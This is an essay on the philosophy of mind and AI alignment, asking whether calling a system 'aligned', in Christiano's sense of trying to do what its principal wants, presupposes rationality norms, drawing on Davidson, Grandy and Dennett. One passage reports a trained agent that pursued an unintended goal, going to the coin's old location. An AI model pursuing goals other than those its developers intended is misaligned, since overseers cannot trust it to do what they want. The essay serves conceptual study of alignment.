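# Whether attributing wants and intentions to people and AI systems presupposes norms of rationality

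## What "trying to do what someone wants" claims

People explain what others do by citing what they believe, want and intend. When a woman turns back at her front door to fetch an umbrella, her neighbour concludes that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call these mental states attitudes, meaning states with a content, such as the belief that it will rain, and they disagree about what it takes to have one. Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that we can attribute wants or intentions to a person only by applying standards of rationality, for example that she takes the means to her ends. Naturalists reply that a want is an ordinary fact about causes, functions or dispositions, and that an observer could in principle find one in a thoroughly unreasonable person.

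The dispute bears on artificial intelligence research because, in one common usage, an AI system is "aligned" when it is trying to do what the person it works for wants. "Trying" and "wants" are words from everyday psychology. If applying them presupposes norms of rationality, then so does calling a system "aligned", even apart from any moral question.

### The apples and the oranges

This wording of the definition comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The operator is whoever the system acts for. Economists call this person the principal, a term now also used in writing on alignment.

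Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Suppose the assistant thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned, because he intends the definition de dicto rather than de re. The two Latin terms mark a difference in where the phrase "what H wants" stands:

- De dicto: A is trying to bring it about that (A does whatever H wants).
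- De re: H wants oranges, and A is trying to bring it about that (A gets oranges).

On the de dicto reading, the phrase is part of the content of A's aim. On the de re reading, an onlooker uses the phrase only to pick out the oranges, and A has to be going after those, under whatever description. The apple buyer is therefore trying to do what someone wants on the de dicto reading but not on the de re one. A machine that went after oranges on every trip, with no notion that anybody wanted them, would meet only the de re condition.

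Christiano chose the de dicto reading to separate motive from knowledge and ability. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a bad side effect, or fail to realise that H would mind it. It can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching it more about H would make it a better assistant but, in his usage, no more aligned. He grants that a broader definition, or the de re reading, would also be defensible, but he likes them less because they include many other problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

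An observer can call the apples an error, though, only after deciding what the assistant was trying to do. Suppose H complains, the assistant replies that it has understood, and the next week it brings apples again. It may have forgotten. But if it is still bringing apples in the twentieth week, and the rest of the shopping has always been right, the better guess is that it is trying to get apples. Each trip, taken alone, fits both explanations. The observer chooses between them by relying on an expectation about how anything with a given aim and given information would act. Interpretationists and naturalists disagree about the status of that expectation.

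### What Christiano left open

Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise" for two reasons, one of which is that it is unclear how to apply "intention", "incentive" or "motive" to an AI system at all. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its developers optimised it for. He compares this to evolution, where natural selection optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, yet it is wrong to say that a human being has an incentive to maximise it. A couple who use contraception are not failing in an attempt to have as many descendants as possible. What counts as a mistake depends on which aim we attribute to an agent, and knowing what the agent was optimised for does not settle which aim to attribute.

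The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a parallel case in machine learning, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin in later tests, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Its behaviour during training had fitted "get the coin" and "go to that spot" equally well, so no one could tell from the training objective which of them, if either, the agent was pursuing.

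There is also no agreed formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) surveys attempts at one and cites a standard textbook on multi-agent systems that called the enterprise "the road to hell". The paper instead offers a quantitative measure, an "intention quotient". An agent shows commitment to a goal if its quotient stays high from some point on and drops markedly only when the agent believes that it has reached the goal or that the goal is no longer feasible. This test is sensible, but it also fairly describes how a reasonable agent treats its goals, so an agent that dropped its goals at random would not count as having intended them.

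The other source of imprecision is the principal, H. Christiano calls "what H wants" "even more problematic than 'trying'". He makes clarifying it part of the alignment problem, and writes that without more clarity, nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists several things that a person's intention might be: an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. These can easily differ. H may have said "apples", may have had a dessert for six in mind, and may be delighted when the assistant comes home with plums. The critique also warns that people can reconstruct intentions afterwards, making almost any harmful result "unintended", and it recommends fixing the intention before the outcome is known. It adds that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish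 misalignment, which Christiano's apple buyer already illustrates.

The de dicto reading does not avoid this second difficulty. Anyone who calls a system aligned in Christiano's sense attributes a want to the principal and an aim to the system, and the content of the aim includes the want. If it is unsettled what H wants, it is also unsettled what would fulfil the system's aim. The system must also attribute wants itself, because it cannot aim at whatever H wants without treating H as someone who wants things. Christiano accordingly expects an aligned AI to decide whether to ask H about apples and oranges by weighing how much H cares about the matter, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. He also allows that it may make no sense to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if the assistant is too limited to recognise or communicate with H.

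### Later versions

Christiano appears not to have replaced the definition. The original post still had its 2018 wording in late September 2026. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he gave the property a more specific name, intent alignment, and explained it as "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". The principal did change in the interview, from H to "you", then to "we", and to humanity in his example of a bad outcome, where an AI wants paperclips and people want human flourishing.

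Other definitions depart further from Christiano's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a model as misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. This makes the developer the principal and requires a conflict of goals, whereas Christiano's definition depends only on whether the system is trying to do what its principal wants. A model with no goals would be neither misaligned by the report's definition nor aligned by Christiano's. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that one must specify for whom a system is aligned, to what degree and by what standard. It counts a system as misaligned whenever its objectives are wrongly specified or the principal and agent have unequal information. Read literally, that makes the assistant that buys the apples misaligned, since H knows something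 about fruit that the assistant does not.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that researchers use "alignment" for at least three ideals. For some, an aligned system reliably does the tasks people give it, and any shortfall from fully competent output is misalignment. Others apply the word to systems that do not worsen undesirable social trends, or to systems that do not optimise for undesirable effects in the world. Jha and colleagues argue that supposedly technical definitions conceal normative disagreements, by which they mean disagreements over which ideal to choose. Interpretationism suggests that norms could remain even after everyone had agreed on an ideal, because they are part of what "want" and "try" mean.

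None of these revisions removes the psychological vocabulary. "Goals" and "intentions" replace "trying" and "wants", and the same question arises about them.

### Attitudes and the norms of rationality

Three kinds of attitude matter most here. A belief represents the world as being a certain way. To desire, or want, something is to favour the world's being a certain way, and to intend something is to have settled on doing it. A person can want both to stay in and to go out on the same evening, but she cannot sensibly intend both.

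Rationality norms are standards for such attitudes and for the actions that flow from them. Four of them recur throughout the debate:

- Consistency: do not hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of believing that you are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that you have overcooked the eggs.
- Closure under consequence: believe what follows from your beliefs. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six and that it is now seven should believe that the shop is shut.
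- Means to ends: intend what you believe to be necessary for your ends. Someone who intends to bake an apple pie, and believes that she must buy apples to do it, should intend to buy apples.
- Transitive preference: if you prefer apples to pears and pears to plums, prefer apples to plums.

If closure required an agent to believe every consequence of its beliefs, the agent would need infinitely many beliefs, so a usable version covers only consequences that are obvious and matter at the time. The norms also don't specify how to fix a violation. The cook can give up any one of the three beliefs, and the baker can give up on making the pie.

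All four concern how attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates this from the question of whether someone ought to have, or has reason to have, a given attitude. A burglar who wants the silver, believes it is in the study and goes there is coherent, and so is an AI system that helps him. Christiano makes a similar distinction. His problem is how to give an AI the right motive, and he treats working out what is actually right as a separate problem. The norms in "trying to do what H wants", if there are any, therefore need not be moral ones.

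Coherence might still matter to the definition. If H prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, H will prefer another fruit to whichever one the assistant brings. And if the parts of an AI system work against one another, there may be no single thing the system as a whole is trying to do.

### Three readings

The neighbour who saw the woman fetch her umbrella assumed that she was acting sensibly given what she believed and wanted. Without that assumption, what he saw would fit almost any beliefs and desires. She might have expected sunshine, or wanted to get soaked, and picked up the umbrella anyway. Everyone in the debate can agree that he relied on the assumption, but they disagree about what kind of assumption it was. The disagreement shows when someone doesn't act sensibly. Suppose that on another day the woman looks at the clouds, says that it is going to pour and that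 she hates getting wet, then walks past the umbrella and leaves without it.

On the evidential reading, assuming rationality is a useful method for finding out what someone believes and wants, much as a nurse assumes that the thermometer works. The woman has her beliefs and wants whatever the neighbour assumes. Her conduct is a reason to look further, since she may have been joking or distracted. She may also have believed and wanted what she said but failed to act on it, and the method doesn't rule out that she lives her whole life like that.

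The constitutive reading rules out this last possibility. On this reading, having attitudes at all consists partly in meeting standards of rationality to some degree. The woman could forget her umbrella once and still have beliefs about rain. But if she never sheltered from any rain, never acted on any forecast, and asserted and denied in the same breath that it was raining, she would have no beliefs about rain for the neighbour to discover. Davidson's principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find people largely consistent, rational and right about the world, is usually understood this way. Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, often is too. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) puts the issue for machines this way: a critic may call talk of their agency a useful heuristic for describing what are really mechanisms,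 but for anyone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously, that usefulness is at least good evidence that the systems are agents.

The normative reading adds that the standard is a real "ought". The woman who walked past the umbrella did something wrong by her own lights, and she ought to have taken it or else changed her mind about the rain or about getting wet. This goes beyond the constitutive reading, because coherence might be a condition of having attitudes without being binding on anyone, just as a figure must have three sides to be a triangle but no figure ought to be a triangle. Even some philosophers who speak of rational requirements don't think these give people reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Darwall holds that a person who neglects the means to their ends is irrational because they violate a requirement of coherence, but that this requirement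 has no consequences for what they have reason to do.

The readings differ on whether "aligned" is a purely descriptive word. If only the evidential reading is right, an engineer who calls a system aligned is simply reporting a fact about its motives and its principal's, and norms of rationality belong to the test she used. Under the constitutive reading, she may still be describing something, but part of what she describes is how well behaviour fits a standard, both for the principal and for the system. This fit comes in degrees, so if the principal's or the system's choices are disorderly enough, there may be no fact about whether the system is aligned, and further measurement would not produce one.

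If the normative reading is also right, the engineer's report includes a claim about what the assistant ought to do. Suppose the assistant believes that H wants oranges, can get them as easily as apples, has no competing aim, and buys apples. Anyone who still says it was trying to do what H wants is saying that, given its own aim, it ought to have bought oranges. Two engineers could agree about every mechanism inside the system and everything it will ever do, and still disagree about whether it ought to have bought them.

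Christiano expects his imprecise definition to correspond to a more precise concept that "cleaves reality at the joints". The evidential reading fits this expectation best, since it treats motives as facts to be discovered. The constitutive reading is compatible with it if coherence is itself a precise enough property to be that concept. On the normative reading, even a precise account of how the system works would leave out part of what "aligned" means.

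## Davidson's argument that interpretation requires charity

The best-known argument for the constitutive reading began as an argument about translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language with no dictionary or related language to go by, a task he called radical translation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, the linguist can use only what the speakers do and what stimulates their senses when they do it. Quine advised the linguist to distrust any translation on which the speakers assert something startlingly false, such as that the sun is out during a downpour.

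The phrase "principle of charity" comes from Neil Wilson, who proposed in 1959 that we take a speaker's name to refer to whichever individual makes as many of the speaker's statements true as possible. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, extended the principle from names and sentences to beliefs, wants and intentions. He also came to think that interpretation requires it.

### What the interpreter has to go on

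Davidson replaced "translation" with "interpretation" because a person can translate one sentence into another without understanding either. His radical interpreter starts out knowing neither what a speaker's words mean nor what she believes. The interpreter has only what an observer on the spot could see, namely her surroundings, her behaviour, and which sentences she holds true, whereas David Lewis later gave his own interpreter every physical fact about the speaker. Davidson thought an interpreter could detect that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what any of her sentences mean, much as a tourist can tell that two people disagree without knowing what about.

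The interpreter wants a theory that states, for every sentence of the language, the conditions under which it is true. Davidson took the form of the theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. An English theory of German, for instance, should imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Since a language has infinitely many sentences, the theory must derive their truth conditions from a finite vocabulary, and a mistake about one word will make the theory wrong about many sentences.

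Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what she believes and what she takes the sentence to mean. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that a speaker who believes that p, and takes her sentence s to mean that p, will hold s true. An interpreter could work out her belief from the meaning of s, or the meaning from her belief, but he knows neither. Her actions add another unknown, because they depend on what she wants as well as what she believes. Davidson (2004) writes in *Problems of Rationality* that there are "too many unknowns for the number of equations".

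Suppose that the woman with the umbrella speaks a language the interpreter has never heard. It is pouring. She looks out of the door, says "zeb talu" with evident sincerity, and takes the umbrella. Here are four accounts of what happened:

| "Zeb talu" means | She believes | She wants |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | It is raining, and umbrellas keep rain off | To stay dry |
| The sun is blazing | The sun is blazing, and umbrellas give shade | To stay out of the sun |
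| It is raining | It is raining, and umbrellas make people wetter | To get soaked |
| It is raining | It is raining, and umbrellas keep rain off | To get soaked |

The interpreter has seen nothing that contradicts any of these interpretations, and watching her for longer won't settle the matter by itself. If she towels her hair when she gets home, someone who holds that she believes the sun is blazing can add that she thinks her hair is wet with sweat. If she leaves the umbrella behind on sunny days, he can add that she thinks those days are dull. An interpreter can keep any interpretation in the table by attributing enough mistakes to her.

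The principle of charity rules this out. In his later work Davidson divided it into two parts, coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker's attitudes and actions largely rational in relation to one another. This counts against the bottom row, where she wants to get soaked and deliberately prevents it. It doesn't count against her believing that the sun is blazing or that umbrellas make people wetter, because taking the umbrella would be sensible given those beliefs and the wants paired with them. Correspondence counts against these beliefs because it requires the interpreter to find her beliefs largely true, especially those about her surroundings. He should therefore assume that a sentence she accepts whenever it rains is about rain. Once he knows what the sentence means, he knows what she believes and can make a good guess at what she wants.

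To interpret a whole language, Davidson's interpreter begins with logic. If a speaker accepts "a is b" and "a is tall", she should also accept "b is tall", whatever "tall" means, and the interpreter can use patterns like this to work out which of her words means "is". He then turns to sentences about what is happening around them. If she accepts a sentence when the coffee is ready and rejects it when it isn't, he tentatively translates it as "the coffee is ready". He interprets her more theoretical words through what she counts as evidence for applying them, then goes back and revises his earlier interpretations. He has to assume some coherence from the start, because he could not identify a word for "not" in the speech of someone who accepted sentences and their negations indiscriminately. Davidson offered this procedure as a "conceptual exercise" to show how belief, desire and meaning depend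 on one another, not as a description of how people really come to understand each other.

### From a method to a condition on having attitudes

Someone who accepts only the evidential reading can follow this recipe without objection. Davidson went further in *Mental Events*, an essay of 1970, and in the papers that followed it. His reasoning, put in numbered steps, runs roughly like this:

1. An attitude is the attitude it is because of its place in a pattern, made up of its causes in the world and its relations to the person's other attitudes and to her actions.
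2. The relations that make up this pattern are largely rational ones.
3. So a state that lacked most of these relations would not be that attitude, whether it is a belief about rain or a desire for oranges.
4. So a creature whose states mostly lacked such relations would have no attitudes at all.
5. So any creature that has attitudes is largely rational, and no observation could show otherwise.

Davidson writes that a belief that it is about to rain would hardly be that belief if it had no tendency to make someone who wanted to stay dry take some action, such as carrying an umbrella. He also argues that we cannot credit a person with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless she has many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. He concludes that rationality "in this primitive sense, is a condition of having thoughts at all".

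None of the five steps mentions an interpreter, which is an advantage. An argument that went directly from "nobody could interpret this creature" to "this creature has no thoughts" would have a gap, because the failure might be the interpreter's. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* raises questions of this kind about the force of the conclusions Davidson draws about belief by adopting the interpreter's position.

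Davidson's case for correspondence does depend on the interpreter, however. He argues that language is by nature public, so interpreters must be able to work out what a speaker means from public evidence, and that they could not do this unless her beliefs were largely true. Ludwig grants that language is a means of communication, but thinks this requires only that the speaker could be understood by people who share most of her beliefs and whose language can express much the same things. Davidson needs the stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret her correctly in any circumstances. Ludwig also points out that real interpreters know the speaker is a human being, built as they are and living in similar surroundings, whereas Davidson's interpreter isn't allowed this knowledge. This is surely why nobody in the street would take the blazing-sun interpretation seriously, since human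 eyes don't mistake rain for sunshine. An interpreter of an AI system has far less knowledge of this sort, so he must either rely more on charity or study how the system works.

The case for coherence is stronger, although step 2 leaves open how much rationality the pattern contains. In Ludwig's example, we would not attribute the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer to someone who didn't also believe that guns fire bullets and that drawers open. But a person could have all those beliefs and still reason badly about nearly everything else, and Ludwig admits that such examples alone do not exclude an agent who reasons "mostly ineptly". To exclude one, he asks us to imagine someone's attitudes becoming gradually less coherent until we no longer feel able to call what is left an agent. Most people would probably reach such a point, though perhaps not the same one, and Ludwig himself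 expects the boundary to be vague. The argument therefore supports more than the evidential reading, since it is hard to say what would make a state a belief about rain if it had none of the usual connections. But it supports only a minimum of coherence, which may be a good deal lower than "largely rational". And a naturalist who thinks that causes or functions alone fix what a state is about will not grant step 1.

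Davidson applied the view to computers as well. In Alan Turing's test for machine thought, an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers. Marcia Cavell's introduction to *Problems of Rationality* explains that Davidson thought this test lets the interrogator observe too little. To find out whether the machine means anything by its answers, we would have to see what in the shared world causes them, and the machine would need a history of interacting with people and things. Knowing its program would not be enough either. We could say that the program represented ends or strategies, but this would not entitle us to interpret the machine as having them. If Davidson is right, an engineer who finds a representation of "what H wants" inside an AI system has not yet shown that the system is trying to bring about what H wants.

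### Why there are no strict laws of the mind

In *Mental Events*, Davidson compares attributing attitudes with measuring length. "Longer than" is transitive, as preferences are supposed to be. Suppose we lay rods side by side and find a longer than b, b longer than c, and c longer than a. We could give up transitivity, but then we would have no consistent way of assigning lengths to anything. We could also blame the test, or decide that the rods are not rigid. Davidson doesn't think we are forced to choose any particular one of these answers. The laws of length, taken together, are part of what makes something a rigid object with a length. Similarly, he says, we can attribute a belief or a want to someone only within a theory that makes sense of her attitudes as a whole.

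So far the comparison supports only the constitutive reading, because no rod ought to be longer than another. Davidson nevertheless regarded the attribution of attitudes as irreducibly normative. To decide whether a belief fits with a woman's other thoughts, an interpreter has to judge what it would be reasonable for her to think, and he can judge only by his own standards. A physicist measuring rods also needs standards of good reasoning, but she doesn't have to apply them to the rods. *The Normativity of Intentionality* identifies three claims about this normative element across Davidson's writings. They are that it is compatible with our reports of people's beliefs being descriptive, that it is constitutive of thought, and that it is distinctive of thought. Philosophers dispute whether any of this amounts to an "ought", and Timothy Schroeder has argued that Davidson's theory of mind is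 not normative at all.

Davidson used this element to deny that there are strict psychophysical laws, which would connect mental states with physical ones precisely and without exception. Suppose neuroscientists propose that whenever a brain is in state B, its owner believes that it is raining. One morning they find the woman's brain in state B while she hangs out her washing, having left the umbrella indoors and remarked on the clear sky. The law implies that she believes it is raining, but everything else we know about her indicates that she doesn't. If we go by her conduct, the law has an exception. If we go by the brain scan, then on Davidson's view we are no longer talking about belief. We must be able to revise the attitudes we attribute to a person in light of how those attitudes fit together, and a strict law would prevent this. Davidson accepts rough generalisations. State B might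 be an excellent guide to what she believes, but nobody could refine it into a perfect one.

Davidson denied that mental events, described as mental, fall under strict laws, and this led him to conclude that they are physical. He assumed that a cause and its effect always fall under some strict law, and decisions cause arms to move. If no strict law mentions decisions as such, the law must be a physical one, so the decision must also have a physical description. He called this position anomalous monism, "anomalous" because no strict law covers mental events described as mental, and "monism" because there is only one kind of event. He therefore agrees with naturalists that wants cause what people do, but disagrees with them about what it takes for a cause to count as a want.

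The denial of strict laws is less secure than the claim about patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* notes that the interdependence of attitudes cannot establish it, because measurements of length depend on one another too, as Davidson later acknowledged. Jaegwon Kim tried to supply a better argument. Let M1 be the state of believing that p and that p entails q, and let M2 be the state of believing that q. Kim holds that anyone in M1 is necessarily in M2. Now suppose that strict laws tie M1 to the brain state P1, and M2 to the brain state P2:

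- P1 ↔ M1
- P2 ↔ M2
- M1 → M2, therefore P1 → P2

A principle of rationality that holds in every possible world would then imply a law of brain physiology that could have been otherwise. Kim concludes that we must reject the laws connecting mind and brain. According to the encyclopedia, however, Davidson also rejects strict laws between mental states, so M1 → M2 may equally be the claim to reject. And if M1 → M2 is only a norm about what a person should believe, it implies nothing about what she will believe or about her brain, so Kim's argument works only if the norm also describes how people think. Davidson did hold that it must do so to a significant degree, though never without exceptions.

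### Room for irrationality

If a mind must be largely rational, it may be hard to see how anyone can be irrational. Davidson calls the doctrine that nobody is irrational the "Plato Principle", after Socrates' claim that people act badly only out of ignorance, and he thinks it plainly false. He also rejects the opposite doctrine, that an alien passion overpowers the weak-willed person, because her action would then not be intentional.

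Davidson adapts an example from Freud in which a man stumbles on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, and he goes back to return it to the path, even though he judges that, all things considered, the danger isn't worth the time and trouble. He has a reason for going back, so his action is intentional and can be explained in the ordinary way. But he also holds that one should do what one judges best, everything considered, which Davidson calls the principle of continence. His desire to move the branch causes him to ignore this principle, and although the desire is a reason for going back, it isn't a reason against the principle. Davidson thinks irrationality typically involves one mental state causing another without being a reason for it. In wishful thinking, for example,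 a man's wish for shapely calves causes him to believe that he has them, although the wish isn't evidence for the belief.

One person's mental state often causes another person's without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my want causes your craving to see the flower but gives you no reason for it. Davidson proposes that something similar happens within one person, whose mind has overlapping parts, each fairly coherent in itself. A man can then believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not, as long as he never puts the two beliefs together. But nobody can believe the plain contradiction that he is bald and not bald, so an interpreter who attributes that belief to someone has made a mistake.

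It isn't clear that explaining weakness of will requires dividing the mind this way. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* quotes, and rejects, John Heil's simpler explanation that a desire can move a person more strongly than its place in her own ranking would suggest. Davidson concedes that dividing the mind goes against charity, because inconsistency makes people harder to interpret, but he answers that this is a matter of degree. Small lapses are intelligible against a mostly rational background, while large ones destroy that background. He suggests that this is why Aristotle held that nobody could be habitually weak-willed. By the same reasoning, weakness of will could explain one of the apple buyer's trips, but not twenty in a row.

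### Whose standards count

Davidson says that interpreters should find other people consistent, right about the world and attracted to what is good, "all by our own lights". This seems to let interpreters impose their own standards on everyone, a worry he addresses with the example of an imaginary tenant. She can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. She prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small, because each time the extra room costs little more. But she prefers the small to the large, because the difference in rent is too great. Her preferences are circular, and Davidson tells her that this is irrational. She replies that those are his standards, not hers. Offered all three houses, she would take the large one, and she prefers the small to the large only when the medium is not available.

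Davidson admits he might have trouble explaining what is wrong with this. He could show that she would accept a series of bets that was bound to lose her money, but he thinks this argument needs "plenty of questionable assumptions". He concludes that he was wrong to ask her to accept the principles of decision theory, because she already subscribes to them. So does everyone who has attitudes, since without those principles there would be no preferences to discuss.

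This is too quick, because we understand the tenant perfectly well even though she seems to violate transitivity. Either transitivity is not a standard that every thinker must meet, or she meets it in a sense so weak that it allows circular preferences. Davidson partly concedes this when he adds that there is no definite list of basic principles and that the background of rationality can be made up in various ways. His argument then shows that a person with wants must satisfy many norms, but not that she must satisfy any particular one. So a principal with circular preferences among fruits could still want things.

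Stephen Stich, following Christopher Cherniak, questions whether thinkers must share even simple inferences. He imagines people who find our easiest inferences hard and our hardest ones easy. Ludwig doubts that the story is coherent, because these people would need to have our concepts, and we wouldn't say that someone had the concept "and" if she couldn't infer "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet". That seems right for "and", but it is less obvious for preferences and plans, where no single inference is so closely tied to having the attitude.

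### Grandy's principle of humanity

An interpreter who tried only to make people's beliefs come out true would sometimes misunderstand them. One dry morning, a window cleaner is hosing the panes above the woman's door. From inside, she sees water streaming down the glass, says "zeb talu" and picks up her umbrella. This interpreter would translate her words as "water is running down the window" rather than "it is raining", because that makes her right on this occasion as well as on every wet day. That translation misses her mistake: she thinks it is raining, as anyone standing there would have thought.

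Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). It says that an interpreter should attribute the attitudes that make a person intelligible, including understandable mistakes. The interpreter imagines having the person's evidence and limitations, and asks what he would have thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the aim as minimising inexplicable error instead of maximising agreement.

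Davidson could accept most of this, and much of what he wrote already allows for it. Ludwig notes that on one of Davidson's formulations, speakers largely agree with their interpreters "explicable error and ignorance aside". Davidson describes the assumption that other people are much like ourselves as an opening strategy, which we depart from as the evidence comes in. He gives an example from his own life. Coming home one afternoon in Princeton, he walked into the house next door by mistake, found his neighbour's wife there and accepted a drink from her. He assumed the furniture was unfamiliar because his wife had been redecorating, and realised where he was only when he saw that the staircase and the fireplace were on the wrong sides. Nearly everything he believed about the room was false, yet his beliefs are easy to understand, because each was a fairly natural response to what he saw,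 given his initial mistake.

His other reply is that we can explain an error only against a background of true and coherent beliefs, so the principle of humanity also excludes a creature that is mostly irrational. The encyclopedia agrees with him on this. The two principles still require different things of an interpreter. To apply Grandy's, an interpreter must know both what it would be reasonable for people in the woman's position to think and how they tend to go wrong, and the latter is an empirical fact about them, not a norm.

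## Dennett's intentional stance and the objection from predictable irrationality

Davidson's interpreter is trying to understand what people say. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), starts from a different task, predicting what something will do next, and he too concludes that we can attribute beliefs and wants only to what we treat as rational. His example is a chess-playing computer whose human opponent wants to know its next move. The opponent can take any of three "stances" towards it:

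- Physical stance: he uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle he could trace the electricity through every circuit until a move came out, but nobody could do this in practice. The stance is more useful for predicting that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in.
- Design stance: he ignores what the machine is made of and relies on knowing how its program works, assuming that every part does its job. A typist who expects a bell to ring near the margin is doing the same.
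- Intentional stance: he asks what the best move would be for a player with the machine's goals and information, and expects the machine to make it. He assumes both that the machine is working and that its programmers designed it well.

According to Dennett, the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope of winning was to take the intentional stance. He calls something an intentional system if we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour this way. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or what the system is made of, and some researchers now take the same stance towards language models. At the time, Dennett thought it made no difference whether we credit the computer with beliefs or with "belief-analogues", since we would predict the same moves.

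### The beliefs and wants a system ought to have

To take this stance towards something that doesn't play chess, we need to work out what it believes and wants. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives one basic rule for both: attribute the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. A more detailed version, which Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes from another of Dennett's papers, has three parts:

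1. A system believes what it ought to believe, given its senses, its needs and its history. Its beliefs are therefore mostly true and relevant to its life.
2. It wants what it ought to want, given its biological needs and the practicable ways of meeting them. Creatures that evolved want to survive and have offspring, and they want food, safety and health as means to this.
3. It does what it would be rational to do with those beliefs and desires.

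If a mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at another on its right, anyone can predict that it will go right, without having studied mice in mazes. The mouse ought to believe that there is a cat on the left, because it can see one, and it ought to want to avoid the cat, because cats eat mice.

False beliefs need a special explanation. Dennett tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they aren't. We might accept that the man had believed rabbits were birds, but we would want to know how he came to believe it. Dennett expects that story to consist mainly of true beliefs, such as that a clever friend had told him so and wasn't trying to deceive him.

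Davidson's requirement of coherence concerns only how attitudes fit together. Dennett's second rule goes further by implying that a creature ought to want particular things. He doesn't mean this as advice to the creature, however. In 1971 he argued that nobody could follow the advice "believe only what is true", because people already take their beliefs to be true. The norm is instead a condition for attributing beliefs at all, because something whose "beliefs" were mostly false wouldn't be a believer. Dennett therefore accepts the constitutive reading, but not obviously the normative one.

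### The argument from prediction

Dennett assumed rationality mainly because attributions would otherwise be useless. Suppose we say that the mouse believes there is a cat on the left, and also believes that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. We can't predict anything from this unless we also assume that the mouse puts the two beliefs together. Otherwise it might do "something utterly stupid", and Dennett concludes that we would have "no predictive power at all". So crediting something with beliefs means assuming that it also believes what follows from them, which is the norm of closure. Dennett doesn't picture mice thinking about logic, and we can replace the belief about cats and directions with a rule that takes the mouse straight from seeing a cat on one side to going the other way.

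Dennett knew that no actual creature is perfectly rational. If a creature inferred "q" from "p" and "if p, then q" when thinking about food but not about predators, we could drop the general rule and list the subjects on which it makes the inference. But as such lists grow, our predictions become more cumbersome, until we are predicting from the creature's design instead of assuming it is rational. Dennett thought we sometimes treat the insane this way. His example was an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests.

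The example doesn't quite fit. An attendant who wants the patient to come indoors will tell him to stay out, and this works only if the patient understands the suggestion and means to defy it. The attendant still relies on the patient's beliefs and intentions, though not on his good sense.

### Whether the patterns are real

If beliefs and wants are only an aid to prediction, someone who could predict behaviour without them might conclude that there aren't any. Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett with a story about Martians who could calculate everything human beings do from the physics of their particles. Dennett replies that these Martians could still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone, but they may not realise that he could have placed the order with countless other movements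 and the market would have responded in the same way.

On Dennett's view, we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact, and anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs. Not everything qualifies. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there, but we could already predict this without attributing wants or beliefs to it.

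In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. His example uses pictures of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, so the picture shows five black bars. He then added random errors. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. "Bars, with the following exceptions" is shorter as long as there aren't too many exceptions.

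Information theory gives the limit. Suppose each dot has an independent chance q of being the wrong colour. The shortest description then takes, on average, about

900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q),

plus a few bits to describe the bars. With one dot in a hundred wrong, this comes to about 73 bits. With a quarter of them wrong it is about 730, which still saves something, and the saving disappears completely only when half are wrong.

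For Dennett, beliefs and wants likewise give a short description of behaviour, though one with exceptions. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, or if it is already on and exactly two of them are. Otherwise it is off. In principle, one could build a vast configuration of these cells that plays chess. Someone who knew that it played chess could predict what it would do by looking for a good move, without working through trillions of cells as anyone else would have to.

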